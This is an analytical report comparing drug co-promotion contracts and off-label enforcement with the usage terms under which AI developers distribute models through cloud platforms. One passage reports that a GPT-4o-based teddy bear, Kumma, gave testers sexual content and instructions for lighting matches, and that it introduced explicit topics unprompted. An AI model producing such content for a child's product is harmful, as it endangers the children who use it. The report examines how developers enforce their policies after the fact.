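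An indemnity determines which company pays, but it can't prevent a prosecutor from charging either one. Fierce Healthcare's *Abbott’s deal with Purdue shielded it from opioid litigation* therefore overstates the clause's effect when it credits the indemnity with sparing Abbott from the consequences of the $634 million case. The plea documents contain no explanation of why the government charged only Purdue and its executives.

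Purdue's promise to indemnify Abbott also depended on Purdue's ability to pay. Purdue entered bankruptcy in 2019, and the court confirmed its reorganisation plan six years later (Purdue Pharma, 2025). In 2024 a group of hospitals sued Abbott and other companies over opioids, and their complaint notes that Abbott had filed its own claim in Purdue's bankruptcy (Allegiance Specialty Hospital of Greenville, 2024). If that claim rests on the indemnity, Abbott has to compete with many other creditors for the money.

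An indemnity from a company with one dominant product is therefore weakest when the partner needs it most, because the lawsuits that trigger it can also bankrupt the company that gave it. A cautious partner would assume it might have to pay part of a very large penalty, even if the contract sets its share at zero. The published accounts don't suggest that this risk worried Abbott in 1996, when OxyContin had only just reached the market.

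Abbott arranged a second layer of protection in 2013, when it separated its research-based drug business into a new company, AbbVie. AbbVie agreed to indemnify Abbott for legal claims related to that business. The hospitals argue that both companies are liable. They also complain that the schedules showing exactly which liabilities moved to AbbVie are confidential, so outsiders can't tell who would ultimately pay.

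### Tarceva

Genentech and OSI Pharmaceuticals co-promoted Tarceva, which the FDA had approved for some patients with lung or pancreatic cancer. In 2016 they agreed to pay $67 million over allegations that, from January 2006 to December 2011, they had misled doctors about how well it worked for patients with non-small cell lung cancer (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Pharmaceutical Companies To Pay $67 Million To Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*). There was little evidence that the drug helped these patients unless they had never smoked or had a particular mutation in EGFR, a protein that helps cancer cells grow.

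The federal announcement describes this as misleading doctors about effectiveness and never uses the term "off-label", but the Georgia Attorney General's *Genentech, Inc. and OSI Pharmaceuticals Pay $67 Million Dollars* (2016) describes the same settlement as an off-label case. It says that the FDA had approved Tarceva for lung cancer only as a second-line treatment, for use after another therapy had failed, and that the companies promoted it as a first treatment for current and former smokers. Georgia also alleged that they paid kickbacks to encourage prescriptions.

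The two descriptions are compatible. A company that wants doctors to use a drug for an untested purpose usually has to convince them that it works, and without good evidence it is likely to make a misleading claim. But companies can also mislead doctors when promoting approved uses. Purdue misled them about addiction while recommending OxyContin for an approved use, so a partner that stays within the permitted uses can still do serious harm.

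The Tarceva settlement shows little about which company led. It was a single sum, and the announcement attributes the misleading statements to both companies without dividing responsibility or cost between them. BioSpace's *Genentech, OSI Pharma to Fork Over $67 Million for Misleading Info* says they developed the drug jointly, which makes it harder to tell the originator from the partner. It also quotes a company statement that the promotion was entirely proper and lawful. The settlement resolved only allegations, and there was no finding of liability.

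### Who led the violations?

| Drug | Originator | Partner | Who led | Basis for that judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilify | Otsuka | BMS | The partner, with the originator taking part | Allegations in two settlements; BMS admitted no wrongdoing |
| OxyContin | Purdue | Abbott | The originator, with the partner spreading similar claims | Purdue's guilty plea; for Abbott, press reports on internal documents |
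| Tarceva | Genentech and OSI, according to BioSpace | Each promoted it with the other | Unclear; prosecutors accused both | Allegations in one settlement |

BMS appears to have led on Abilify because its managers ran the sales teams. This fits the Ropes & Gray lawyers' finding that most co-promotion agreements gave the larger company the final say. Otsuka also had some influence, since it had its own representatives and, if the allegations are right, helped to direct them.

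Purdue began misleading doctors about OxyContin as soon as the drug was approved, and would probably have done so without a partner. Abbott was the larger company, but Purdue knew the drug, held the trial data and trained its own managers to make the false claims, so the size and control of the sales teams don't explain the misleading promotion. Abbott roughly doubled the number of people selling the drug and could get them into operating theatres and emergency departments, where Purdue had fewer contacts. Annual sales rose from $49 million in OxyContin's first full year to $1.6 billion in 2002, but there is no way to tell how much of that growth came from Abbott, or how much of Abbott's contribution came from misleading claims.

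These cases therefore provide almost no evidence about whether an originator can control a partner that breaks the rules, because neither Otsuka nor Purdue seems to have tried. They do show that a contract giving the originator power over its partner isn't enough, because even with every right to audit Abbott's representatives, Purdue would have found them repeating Purdue's own message.

### What the exposed cases leave out

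These cases are not enough to show that sharing promotion makes violations more likely, because all of them came to light through lawsuits or prosecutions, and there is no matching count of the deals in which both sales forces kept to the label. The Ropes & Gray lawyers looked only at biotechnology companies that took a share in selling their own drugs and still found 35 agreements in about five years, so three scandals could be a small fraction of co-promotion.

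Violations may also be more likely to be exposed when a company has a partner. Suppose 100 drugs are co-promoted and 100 are promoted by one company alone, with ten violations in each group. Whistleblowers expose six violations in the first group, because employees of two companies can report them, but only three in the second. Co-promotion would then look twice as risky even though the true risk was the same. This mechanism is plausible. A former Genentech employee brought the lawsuit that led both Genentech and OSI to settle, and one doctor's lawsuit named both BMS and Otsuka.

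The bias could also run the other way. Abbott's part in selling OxyContin might still be little known if STAT hadn't gone to court over a case that had ended twelve years earlier. When an originator pays the whole settlement, its partner's role may never become public, and the case then looks like one company's misconduct.

Comparing violation rates would not show whether co-promotion affects compliance, even if every violation came to light. Companies tend to seek partners for drugs that could sell widely, and those drugs also offer the most money from off-label use. BMS and Purdue could evidently get into legal trouble without a partner, since BMS's 2007 settlement also covered its pricing of other drugs and Purdue's guilty plea covered conduct by its own staff. A fair test would compare co-promoted drugs with drugs of similar sales potential that one company promoted alone, and follow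 both groups from launch instead of starting with those that ended in court.

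## What can a contract make a partner do?

An originator that wants to restrain its partner has to start with their contract. Janssen Biotech and Immunomedics' *Promotion Agreement* (2019) shows how detailed such a contract can be. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, held the rights to Balversa, a new bladder cancer drug. Immunomedics, which was developing its own cancer drug, agreed to promote Balversa to American doctors for about a year.

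Janssen kept control of nearly everything else. It manufactured the drug, set the price, recorded the sales and had the final say on how both companies promoted it. The version of the contract filed with the US securities regulator omits the commission rate, the sales targets and the required number of visits, but most of the compliance terms are public.

### One permitted use

The contract allows Immunomedics to promote Balversa only for its first approved use. The companies signed it before the FDA had approved the drug, so they described the use they expected, which was treating adults with advanced urothelial cancer (the most common type of bladder cancer) whose tumours had certain genetic changes and had grown despite platinum chemotherapy. They agreed to replace this description with the label's exact wording after approval. A representative who recommended Balversa for patients without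 the genetic changes could not argue that the contract was vague.

The same definition determined which sales visits counted toward the minimum Immunomedics had to make in each period. If Immunomedics fell short, Janssen could end the contract. A visit counted only if the representative presented the drug for the approved use and kept to the label, so an off-label pitch did not count toward the minimum.

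Immunomedics also had to record the date of each visit, the doctor, the representative and the use for which the representative presented the drug. The contract allowed promotion for only one use, so a representative who promoted another had to either record a breach or falsify the entry. Falsifying it would have been easy, because the contract didn't require the doctor to confirm what the representative said.

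The choice of doctors is harder to disguise. Janssen supplied a list naming every doctor the representatives were to visit and ranking each as high, medium or low priority. In the Abilify case, much of the alleged misconduct involved sending representatives to child psychiatrists and nursing homes. Comparing the doctors visited with a list like Janssen's would reveal such visits, unless the originator had itself listed those doctors.

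### Control over what representatives say

Janssen trained the representatives, wrote their exam and set the pass mark. Anyone who failed could not present the drug until they passed a new test. Immunomedics could use only the sales materials Janssen gave it and could not alter them. It had to withdraw any item as soon as Janssen cancelled approval for that item.

Immunomedics also had to pass doctors' medical questions to Janssen. A company may lawfully answer an unprompted question about an off-label use, so a representative might present a sales pitch as an answer. A representative who must send the questions to Janssen's own staff can't use that excuse.

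These controls depend on Janssen's honesty. Immunomedics promised that its representatives would make only truthful statements that matched the label, but under the contract, repeating anything in Janssen's approved materials meets that promise. Janssen promised in return that the materials were truthful. Under a clause like this, Abbott would not have broken its promise by repeating a false claim from one of Purdue's brochures, but it would have if its representatives added their own exaggerations.

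### Checks and pay

Janssen's staff could accompany representatives on their visits, but had to give Immunomedics' sales managers reasonable notice. Representatives who know that someone from Janssen is coming will probably behave better than usual. Janssen could also audit Immunomedics' records, including the visit records, for compliance. Janssen paid for these audits, but Immunomedics had to reimburse the costs if an audit uncovered a violation. Immunomedics also had to report its own violations, and could not destroy records without Janssen's written approval.

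However, the contract measured sales effort much more regularly than compliance. Immunomedics reported its number of visits every month, and a joint team met monthly to discuss them. If the total looked likely to fall short, Immunomedics had 15 working days after the end of the month to produce a plan. Compliance audits and accompanied visits had no timetable and took place only if Janssen asked for them. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, effort goes to the task the employer measures well, and here that task was visiting doctors.

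The payment terms also rewarded sales. Immunomedics earned nothing until Balversa's annual sales passed a baseline, then received a percentage of sales above it, plus lump sums at certain sales thresholds. Suppose, with invented figures, that it received 20% of sales above $50 million and a $2 million bonus at $55 million. If approved uses brought in $48 million, it would earn nothing. Another $10 million from off-label prescriptions would earn it $1.6 million in commission plus the bonus, which is 36% of the off-label sales and almost twice the stated rate. If sales were far below the baseline, the same prescriptions would earn it nothing.

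Janssen could not reclaim the lump sums, because the contract makes them non-refundable. It could withhold other payments if Immunomedics broke the rules in the compliance exhibit, but those rules mostly cover payments, meals and gifts to doctors.

The contract controls every brochure but lets Immunomedics decide how to pay its representatives. It requires only that any bonuses be lawful, appropriate and competitive, and it gives Janssen no authority over them. Janssen even agreed to provide weekly sales figures for each prescriber, partly to help Immunomedics design its bonus scheme, if the pharmacy that held the data consented and the companies could agree on the cost. Janssen may have stayed out of pay decisions to avoid legally becoming the representatives' employer.

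### When the partner breaks the rules

Janssen could end the contract over a serious breach, usually after giving Immunomedics 30 days to fix it, and would then owe no commission on later sales. A separate clause allows termination over health-care compliance, but, probably because of a drafting error, it refers to a paragraph that doesn't exist in the filed compliance exhibit.

Janssen could also suspend promotion immediately for reasons such as safety or legal compliance, but the suspension would have applied to both companies, so Janssen would have had to stop its own representatives as well. A less drastic option was to withdraw its approval of the sales materials, which would have left Immunomedics' representatives with little more than the label.

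Each company agreed to cover the other's losses from third-party claims, including fines and penalties, when its own breach or negligence caused them. In the inequality, Immunomedics' share of the penalty (*s*) would be close to 1 if its representatives invented an off-label pitch, and close to 0 if the problem was a false claim in Janssen's brochure. This indemnity is a much stronger deterrent than one like Abbott's, provided the partner can afford to pay.

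The contract also required Immunomedics' employees to tell Janssen within 24 hours if they learned that a doctor had prescribed Balversa off-label, even though doctors are free to do so. When a case involved no other problem, employees were to record it only if someone volunteered the information, and nobody had to follow it up. Janssen would therefore hear about some off-label use but couldn't measure how common it was.

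These promises don't prove that either company kept them. Whistleblowers have accused other drug companies of issuing legal warnings that nobody was meant to follow. One contract also can't show what is typical, and Janssen was in a better position than most to dictate terms because it was both the originator and the larger company.

### What AI customers agree to

The closest AI equivalent would be the contract between a developer and a cloud platform, but most of these contracts are not public and may contain audit rights and deadlines as strict as Janssen's. The public terms are the ones the platform's customers accept. These terms also serve as an application builder's distribution contract, so the comparison with Immunomedics is fairest for application builders.

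On Amazon Bedrock, the seller and the terms vary by model, as AWS sets out in its list of third-party terms:

| Models on Bedrock | Seller | Rules on use, besides AWS's own | What the customer owes for its users | Who may suspend access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic's Usage Policy | Users must comply too, and the customer is responsible for all activity under its account | Anthropic or AWS |
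| Cohere's models | Cohere | Cohere's usage policy | A user's breach counts as the customer's, and the customer must report it | Cohere, by requiring AWS to act; or AWS |
| Mistral's models | AWS | No list of prohibited uses in Mistral's terms | Only AWS's general rules | AWS |
| OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models | AWS | OpenAI's licence and a separate usage policy | AWS's general rules, plus any in the licence | AWS |

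OpenAI's terms also apply to its newer commercial models on the platform, according to AWS's *Get started with OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna on Amazon Bedrock*.

Customers who use Claude through Google Cloud or Bedrock accept Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic runs the model itself on Microsoft Foundry, so it can presumably block a customer there without Microsoft's help.

Anthropic's commercial terms for Bedrock require users to follow the Usage Policy and hold the customer responsible, but let the customer decide how to make its users comply. They don't include a strict flow-down term, which would require the customer to write the developer's rules into its contracts with its own users. The only notice they require the customer to pass on is that factual claims in Claude's answers may be wrong. The Usage Policy requires other notices for particular uses, such as telling patients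 when AI helped produce a recommendation.

Someone who uses a tutoring app built on Claude may never learn that the Usage Policy exists. The app's builder has a reason to write suitable rules for its users, because Anthropic can suspend the builder over what a user does. But a builder that writes no rules doesn't break the commercial terms until somebody misuses the app.

Cohere's terms go further, requiring a customer that learns of a user's breach to notify Cohere immediately and follow its instructions, which may include blocking that user. Cohere depends heavily on these reports because it receives data on how much each customer uses its models but no prompts or answers, except for material it needs for technical support.

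### Whose policy does the cloud enforce?

AWS adds its own rules for every model. Its Responsible AI Policy prohibits customers from misusing models, including third-party ones, or allowing others to do so. Its Customer Agreement also makes customers responsible for what their users do. These two rules work much like a flow-down term, but they pass down AWS's standards instead of the developer's.

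AWS's standards are looser than Anthropic's in places. AWS prohibits using AI to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control, whereas Anthropic prohibits weapons-targeting software more generally. AWS prohibits "unlawful" tracking and monitoring, while Anthropic prohibits tracking people without their consent and rules out predictive policing. A police force whose predictive policing is legal could therefore break Anthropic's policy without breaking AWS's. To stop the force, AWS would have to act against its own customer over another company's rule.

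AWS can do that, and may also suspend customers who don't answer its questions about a possible violation, according to its page on abuse detection. Its Service Terms also let it demand information to check compliance. When a customer's content breaks the agreement, AWS normally gives the customer two business days to remove it before taking action. But the public terms only permit AWS to act, and don't oblige it to enforce Anthropic's policy. Any such obligation would be in the private contract.

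Anthropic's right to suspend a Bedrock customer has a similar limitation. Its terms allow suspension as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users has broken the policy. But AWS operates the model, so Anthropic would presumably have to ask AWS to cut the customer off. Cohere's terms explicitly allow it to require the platform to suspend a customer, normally after giving the customer 14 days to fix the problem, or sooner if waiting could cause irreparable harm.

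The terms can also protect the cloud provider from the cost of misuse. Luma AI, which sells video and image models on Bedrock, requires customers to cover claims arising from their breaches and gives AWS the right to rely on that indemnity. Abbott was protected by the originator rather than by customers, but both arrangements weaken the partner's incentive to stop violations, because someone else bears the cost if it fails to.

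### How the two sets of terms compare

| | Balversa contract | Public terms for models on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | One use, in the label's exact words | Anything the policies don't prohibit |
| Choice of customers | Janssen names the doctors | The customer chooses its own users, within limits such as supported countries |
| Record of purpose | Every visit record names the use presented | None required, but AWS can ask about intended uses |
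| Training | Janssen trains and tests every representative | None |
| Checks | Accompanied visits and compliance audits | The customer must answer reasonable requests for information |
| Reporting violations | Immunomedics must report its own | Cohere's customers must report users' breaches; Anthropic's commercial terms contain no such duty |
| Rival products | Immunomedics may not promote them | No restriction on using other developers' models |
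| Promises by the buyer | None from doctors or patients | The customer agrees to follow the policy |
| Stopping one buyer | No power to stop a doctor prescribing | The developer or AWS can suspend a single customer |
| Changing the terms | Both companies must sign, though Janssen can update its materials and promotion rules | Anthropic can normally change them with 30 days' notice |

Much of the drug contract would be hard to copy. Janssen could name the approved use in a sentence, but a general-purpose model has too many legitimate uses to list. A developer could still require customers in a few sensitive fields, such as policing or defence, to state their purpose in advance and keep a record of it. An integrator could easily provide that information about its client. A cloud provider with many customers could reasonably ask only those whose business suggested a particular risk.

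One advantage of the AI terms is that a suspended customer loses access, whereas a doctor who has heard an off-label pitch can go on prescribing.

### Could a court enforce a usage policy?

In 2024, Klyman found that no court had yet tested the restrictions in one common family of licences for downloadable models. Later that year, Peter Henderson of Princeton and the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that many of AI developers' terms rest on weak legal ground. They thought this gave developers good reason not to go to court. Developers had suspended accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms.

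Their argument begins with copyright, which protects works that people create. An automated training process sets a model's weights, and the model generates the output, so copyright may not cover either. If it doesn't, the developer has no copyright to license, and a user who ignores the licence's conditions hasn't infringed one.

The developer can instead sue for breach of contract, which in the United States is a matter of state law. But federal copyright law overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and Henderson and Lemley read recent court decisions as extending that principle. They expected little help from laws against hacking or bypassing digital locks. They considered bans on building competing models even weaker than bans on harmful use. They preferred legislation to private terms for deciding which uses of AI should be illegal.

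The copyright problem is most serious for models that people can download. A contract binds only those who agree to it. If one company downloads a model and passes a copy to another that never accepted the licence, the developer may need copyright, which binds everyone, to stop the second company.

Claude on Bedrock is different because customers never receive the weights. They pay for access to a service, and a company can attach conditions to a service without owning a copyright. Customers also accept the terms before they start using it, so there is less doubt about whether they agreed.

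Federal law could still override such a contract, and courts have ruled inconsistently. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use of a telephone directory on disc, even though it assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had broken the site's terms by copying its transcriptions, because the claim was essentially about copying. A ban on predictive policing has much less to do with copying than either dispute did. Henderson and Lemley's argument is therefore persuasive for downloadable models but much weaker for rules against harmful use of a hosted one.

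The lack of court rulings is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a developer could win a case in arbitration without the public hearing about it. Anthropic's Bedrock terms send most disputes to a private arbitrator if the two sides can't settle them within 45 days, although either side can still ask a court for an order to stop a breach. The Balversa contract also requires arbitration and keeps it confidential.

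### Proof, damages and defendants

Even a valid term is of little use in a lawsuit if the developer can't prove that the customer broke it. AWS doesn't share stored prompts from Bedrock with Anthropic, and the prompts might not reveal the customer's purpose. Anthropic can require the customer to cooperate with questions about its use of Claude, but Anthropic needs a reason to ask. Janssen, by contrast, could check records that stated the purpose of every visit.

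Damages are a greater obstacle. Contract law generally compensates a suing company for its own losses, and a customer that breaks the policy usually still pays its bills. Suppose a customer paid Anthropic $10 million over the past year and secretly used Claude for prohibited surveillance. Anthropic's main loss would be damage to its reputation and the resulting loss of business, but its own terms exclude lost revenue and goodwill. It could perhaps recover the cost of its investigation, but its total claim could not exceed the $10 million the customer had paid and would not compensate the people under surveillance.

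An important exception is that if those people sued Anthropic, the customer would have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any judgment against it, without a cap. This indemnity covers court judgments and approved settlements but, unlike the indemnities in the Balversa contract and Cohere's terms, doesn't mention regulators' fines.

Anthropic could strengthen its position by changing the contract. Cohere's contract, for example, caps only Cohere's liability, so the cap doesn't limit what customers owe if they break the rules. A developer could also set in advance how much a customer must pay for a serious breach, which courts generally allow if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm. The developer then wouldn't have to measure its loss, but large customers might refuse to sign.

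The developer also needs someone to sue. Anthropic can sue the application builder that accepted its terms, including over what the builder's users did, but it usually has no contract with those users. Any claim against AWS for failing to act would depend on the private agreement between AWS and Anthropic, and Anthropic would be suing a company that brings in a large share of its sales.

### Cutting off access

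A developer can stop serving a customer without first winning a lawsuit. Anthropic's terms let it suspend service on a reasonable belief and exclude any liability for the customer's losses, so a customer that thinks the suspension was unfair has to bring the dispute itself. OpenAI's action against FoloToy, a Singapore toy maker, shows what suspension can achieve.

FoloToy sold Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear it built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. In November 2025 PIRG, an American consumer group, published tests of AI toys in which Kumma explained how to find and light matches and talked at length about sex (Michigan Public, 2025). When the researchers mentioned "kink", the bear went into detail and asked about the user's preferences, according to AFP.

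The researchers acknowledged that a child was unlikely to use that word or ask the same follow-up questions as an adult. But they were surprised that Kumma kept introducing explicit ideas of its own, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). By 14 November, OpenAI had told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, which prohibit any use that exploits, endangers or sexualises children.

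OpenAI said that it monitored and enforced these rules for every developer using its service, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. Yet it suspended FoloToy only after outsiders tested the company's teddy bear, Kumma, and reported the results. The breach was unusually easy to find because anyone could buy Kumma and talk to it, whereas a consumer group can't test a surveillance system that an integrator has built for a police force.

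By suspending FoloToy, OpenAI also put the blame on the partner, although OpenAI's own model had produced the answers. FoloToy chose to put that model in a children's toy and may have given it poor instructions, but the model could have refused to discuss sex with someone using a teddy bear. If the originator's product contributes to a violation, punishing the partner fixes only part of the problem.

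FoloToy told PIRG that it would withdraw Kumma for a safety audit, and its website listed the bear as sold out. AFP then reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the toy ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, welcomed the companies' action but called the removal of one product "far from a systemic fix", CNN reported.

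The main threat to a partner like FoloToy is *L* in the inequality, the business it loses if the developer drops it. That loss is small if the partner can quickly switch to another model. Suspension stops the developer's model from contributing to the harm, but the harm may continue using a rival's model. Developers could make suspension a stronger deterrent by sharing information about the customers they drop, although a mistaken suspension would then do the customer much more damage.

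OpenAI also had little to lose by dropping a small toy maker. Dropping a major cloud provider or integrator would cost a developer far more revenue and could disrupt many customers who had done nothing wrong. The largest customers can also contest the rules, as the Pentagon did when it objected to Anthropic's usage terms.

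## Who discovered off-label promotion?

A contract can deter a partner only if someone finds out when the partner breaks it. Violations are hard to detect in drug promotion because so much of it happens in private conversation. Two studies, one American and one British, show who reported violations and what those people could see.

### What American whistleblowers reported

*Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* (Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert, 2011) analysed 41 whistleblower complaints from 18 False Claims Act cases between 1996 and 2010. It included only cases that the Department of Justice had joined. Of the 55 whistleblowers, 39 were sales representatives, 11 were sales or accounting managers, and five were doctors who didn't work for the companies they accused.

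All 41 complaints described off-label promotion to doctors, and 35 described gifts or payments to them. The most common aim, in 35 complaints, was to sell the drug for a disease it wasn't approved to treat. Thirty-seven complaints described practices inside the company, which the whistleblowers presented as company-wide rather than the work of a few managers. One whistleblower's employer sold a drug approved for a rare condition and set sales quotas that representatives could meet only by promoting it off-label.

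Twenty-five complaints described attempts to hide the promotion. In 16 of these, company lawyers had warned staff not to promote off-label, but employees generally took the warnings as a way to give the company "plausible deniability". Managers could then give contrary orders orally. One company labeled documents about off-label uses "do not detail", meaning that representatives shouldn't use them in sales visits. According to the whistleblower, the company designed the labels so that representatives could easily remove them. Twelve complaints described direct orders to conceal the promotion, such as orders to delete every mention of off-label marketing from internal reports. Some companies encouraged representatives to leave off-label visits out of their logs.

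An originator that audited such a partner might find a sound policy, suitable training and clean visit records. Written rules are therefore weak evidence of compliance, and sales targets may be more informative. If a territory has 200 patients who qualify for a drug and the representative's quota requires 500, the representative can't meet it without off-label sales.

The sample includes only companies accused of off-label promotion, so it probably leaves out companies whose staff obeyed their lawyers. The 16 complaints therefore don't show that most legal warnings are a sham.

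### Who complained in Britain

Britain leaves most enforcement of its drug marketing rules to the industry. In 1993 the industry's main trade association set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority, which rules on complaints under the association's code. Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari (2016), in *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation*, analysed the 74 cases from 2003 to 2012 in which the authority found off-label promotion. The cases involved 43 companies and 65 drugs.

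Rival companies brought 42 of the cases and health professionals brought 16. Only one came from the authority's own monitoring. Four followed voluntary admissions by companies, and three came from company employees or representatives.

Rivals have a strong reason to complain, because they lose sales when a competitor exaggerates what its drug can do. They also employ people who know the competing drug's approved uses. The promotion targeted doctors in 72 of the 74 cases, but doctors complained much less often than rivals did. Vilhelmsson and colleagues suggest that some doctors may not know which uses are approved.

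For most of the period, a member of the trade association paid a penalty of £2,500 for each breach. All the companies together paid about £260,000 over ten years, or roughly £3,500 per case, which is less than a single printed advertisement typically cost. Nineteen of the 43 companies broke the off-label rule more than once, and ten did so at least three times.

### Why the two systems found different violations

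The British study used the American study's categories, so it is possible to compare the two sets of cases:

| What the case described | US complaints (of 41) | UK rulings (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion to doctors | 41 | 72 |
| Practices inside the company | 37 | 2 |
| Efforts to get insurers or health services to pay | 23 | 2 |
| Promotion to patients | 18 | 3 |

Printed material featured in 70 of the 72 British cases involving doctors. Eleven involved face-to-face promotion, but at conference stands and company presentations rather than in doctors' offices. Rival companies can see advertisements and conference stands, but they don't hear what a representative tells a doctor in private or what a manager tells the representative. Anonymous employees reported both British cases about internal practices. In one, a representative said the company had used an internal conference call to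 encourage off-label promotion of a skin cream to plastic surgeons.

Six drugs, including Abilify, appeared in both countries' cases for the same off-label use. Abilify was approved for schizophrenia. In 2004 the British authority ruled on a leaflet that promoted it for "acute psychosis", which has many other causes. The charge was £2,500. The leaflet appeared during the years when, according to American prosecutors, Otsuka and BMS were sending a special sales force to nursing homes.

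Botox shows a similar contrast. Two British rulings in 2009 concerned sales documents and a paid survey of doctors. In the United States, Botox's maker, Allergan, pleaded guilty to off-label promotion. Prosecutors there described a supposedly independent education website, payments to doctors for attending "advisory boards", and workshops that taught doctors how to bill for unapproved uses.

Part of the difference may be real. European law bans advertising prescription drugs to the public, for example, and companies may have run simpler campaigns in Britain. But the investigators' powers also differed. The Department of Justice can demand internal documents and question witnesses, often over several years. The British authority normally considers only what the two sides submit, and the complainant has to prove the breach.

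Outsiders can also miss a company's influence on what doctors read. Kesselheim, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Conflict of Interest Reporting by Authors Involved in Promotion of Off-Label Drug*, checked 404 articles by experts who, according to whistleblowers, had received money or other support from companies promoting drugs off-label. Only 15% of the articles adequately disclosed the relationship.

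Neither set of cases can show how much off-label promotion went undetected. The American researchers selected cases that whistleblowers had started, so the large number of insiders doesn't show that insiders detect most violations. The whistleblowers' complaints were also allegations untested in court, and several complaints sometimes described the same company's conduct, which may make some practices look more common than they were. The British rulings are stronger evidence that a breach occurred, although some breaches may have been accidental. But the rulings depend on who chose to complain, so a year with more rulings may have had more complaints rather than more breaches.

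### What the FDA could see

The FDA looks for violations itself. Drug companies must send it their final promotional materials when they first use them. GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2008) found that the FDA's promotion office had the equivalent of 44 full-time staff and received 68,288 items in 2007, or about 1,550 per person. Staff spent most of their time on drafts that companies had submitted voluntarily. They reviewed only a small portion of the final materials and did not record how many.

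The FDA sent 42 letters about off-label promotion from 2003 to 2007, and in 31 of these cases even its limited review had found at least one violation in the materials companies submitted. A regulator can therefore detect printed violations without waiting for a complaint. British companies didn't have to submit their published materials routinely, which may help explain why the authority's own monitoring produced only one case.

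The FDA did much worse with hidden campaigns. The Department of Justice reached 11 settlements involving off-label promotion in the same five years, and none began with the FDA's promotion office. Between 1997 and 2007, the FDA sent no letter about Abilify's promotion, although prosecutors alleged that the off-label campaign lasted almost four years. The FDA received about 150 complaints a year about all kinds of promotion, but it often couldn't confirm what a representative had told a doctor, and the doctor might not have realised that the conversation was improper.

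Only one of the 11 settlements involved conduct that the FDA had already written to the company about. In 2001 the FDA challenged Schering-Plough over the promotion of Temodar, a brain cancer drug. The company replied that the violation was an isolated incident, but the promotion was part of a national campaign, and Schering-Plough later agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to make false statements to the FDA. An originator that asks its partner to explain a single violation could easily get the same answer.

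The FDA has recently become more active, although it cut jobs in April 2025, including in the promotion office, according to Hall Render's *Enforcement Marches On* (2025). FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters* (2025) reported that on 9 September the agency released forty letters about 29 drugs within about 15 minutes. King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) attributes that year's surge mainly to a crackdown on drug advertising, particularly to consumers. Anyone can see those advertisements, so the surge doesn't suggest that the FDA has become better at detecting what representatives say in private.

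### Do rewards bring insiders forward?

When the government joins a False Claims Act case and recovers money, the whistleblower usually receives 15% to 25% of it. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people who had received such rewards. Their median reward was $3 million after tax and lawyers' fees.

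All 26 said the money hadn't motivated them. Only six had set out to use the False Claims Act. Others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had sued because friends or relatives encouraged them. But people may not want to admit they acted for money, and the researchers couldn't compare the 26 with employees who knew about fraud and kept quiet.

The interviews suggest that rewards may matter more as compensation than as motivation. Cases took almost five years on average. Of the 22 whistleblowers who worked for the accused companies, 18 said their employer had pressured them, and only two still worked in the industry afterwards. Several lost their savings or homes. An employee who expects this may need the prospect of a large payment to come forward, even if their reasons are ethical.

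Most of these employees, 18 in all, had complained internally first, but 12 said their superiors dismissed their concerns and told them to do as instructed. Sixteen had learned of the conduct after joining the company or moving to a new position in it. New staff may be more likely to question practices that their colleagues have come to accept.

Whistleblowers have become central to American enforcement. Almashat and colleagues at Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that the share of the drug industry's payments to the government that came from whistleblower cases rose from 9% in 1991–2000 to 67% in 2001–2010. In the 2025 fiscal year, cases started by whistleblowers brought in more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion recovered under the False Claims Act across all industries, according to Chou, McElroy and McGuinness (2026). British law gives whistleblowers some protection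 but no comparable reward, which may be one reason so few employees appear in the British cases.

The American system faces a legal threat. In 2024 a federal court in Florida ruled the Act's whistleblower provisions unconstitutional. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2026 but sent two other constitutional objections back to the lower court, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). Challenges are also pending in two other appeals courts, as Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes.

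### Could an originator watch its partner?

An originator can buy information about what happens in doctors' offices, so it doesn't have to rely on whistleblowers. Market research companies pay doctors to fill in a short form after each sales visit, and drug companies typically buy the results. Steinman, Harper and colleagues (2007), in *Characteristics and Impact of Drug Detailing for Gabapentin*, obtained 116 of these forms, mostly from 1996, about visits by Parke-Davis representatives to promote gabapentin. At the time, the FDA had approved the drug only as an additional treatment for certain epileptic seizures.

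The main message included an off-label use in 44 of the 115 visits with a recorded message (38%). The doctors recorded the messages on forms soon after the visits, without knowing that anyone would use them in a lawsuit. A company that bought such forms could therefore have detected the off-label promotion, but these became public only because of a subpoena in a whistleblower's case. The sample covers one drug that was already the subject of a lawsuit, so 38% isn't an estimate for the industry. The forms also don't show whether the doctor had asked about the off-label use first, which would have made the representative's answer lawful.

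Records of which doctors a partner visits are a less reliable sign of off-label promotion than the Abilify case suggests. Neurologists, the obvious doctors to visit about an epilepsy drug, heard off-label messages about gabapentin roughly as often as other doctors did. Checking doctors' specialties would therefore have missed many of the visits that included off-label promotion.

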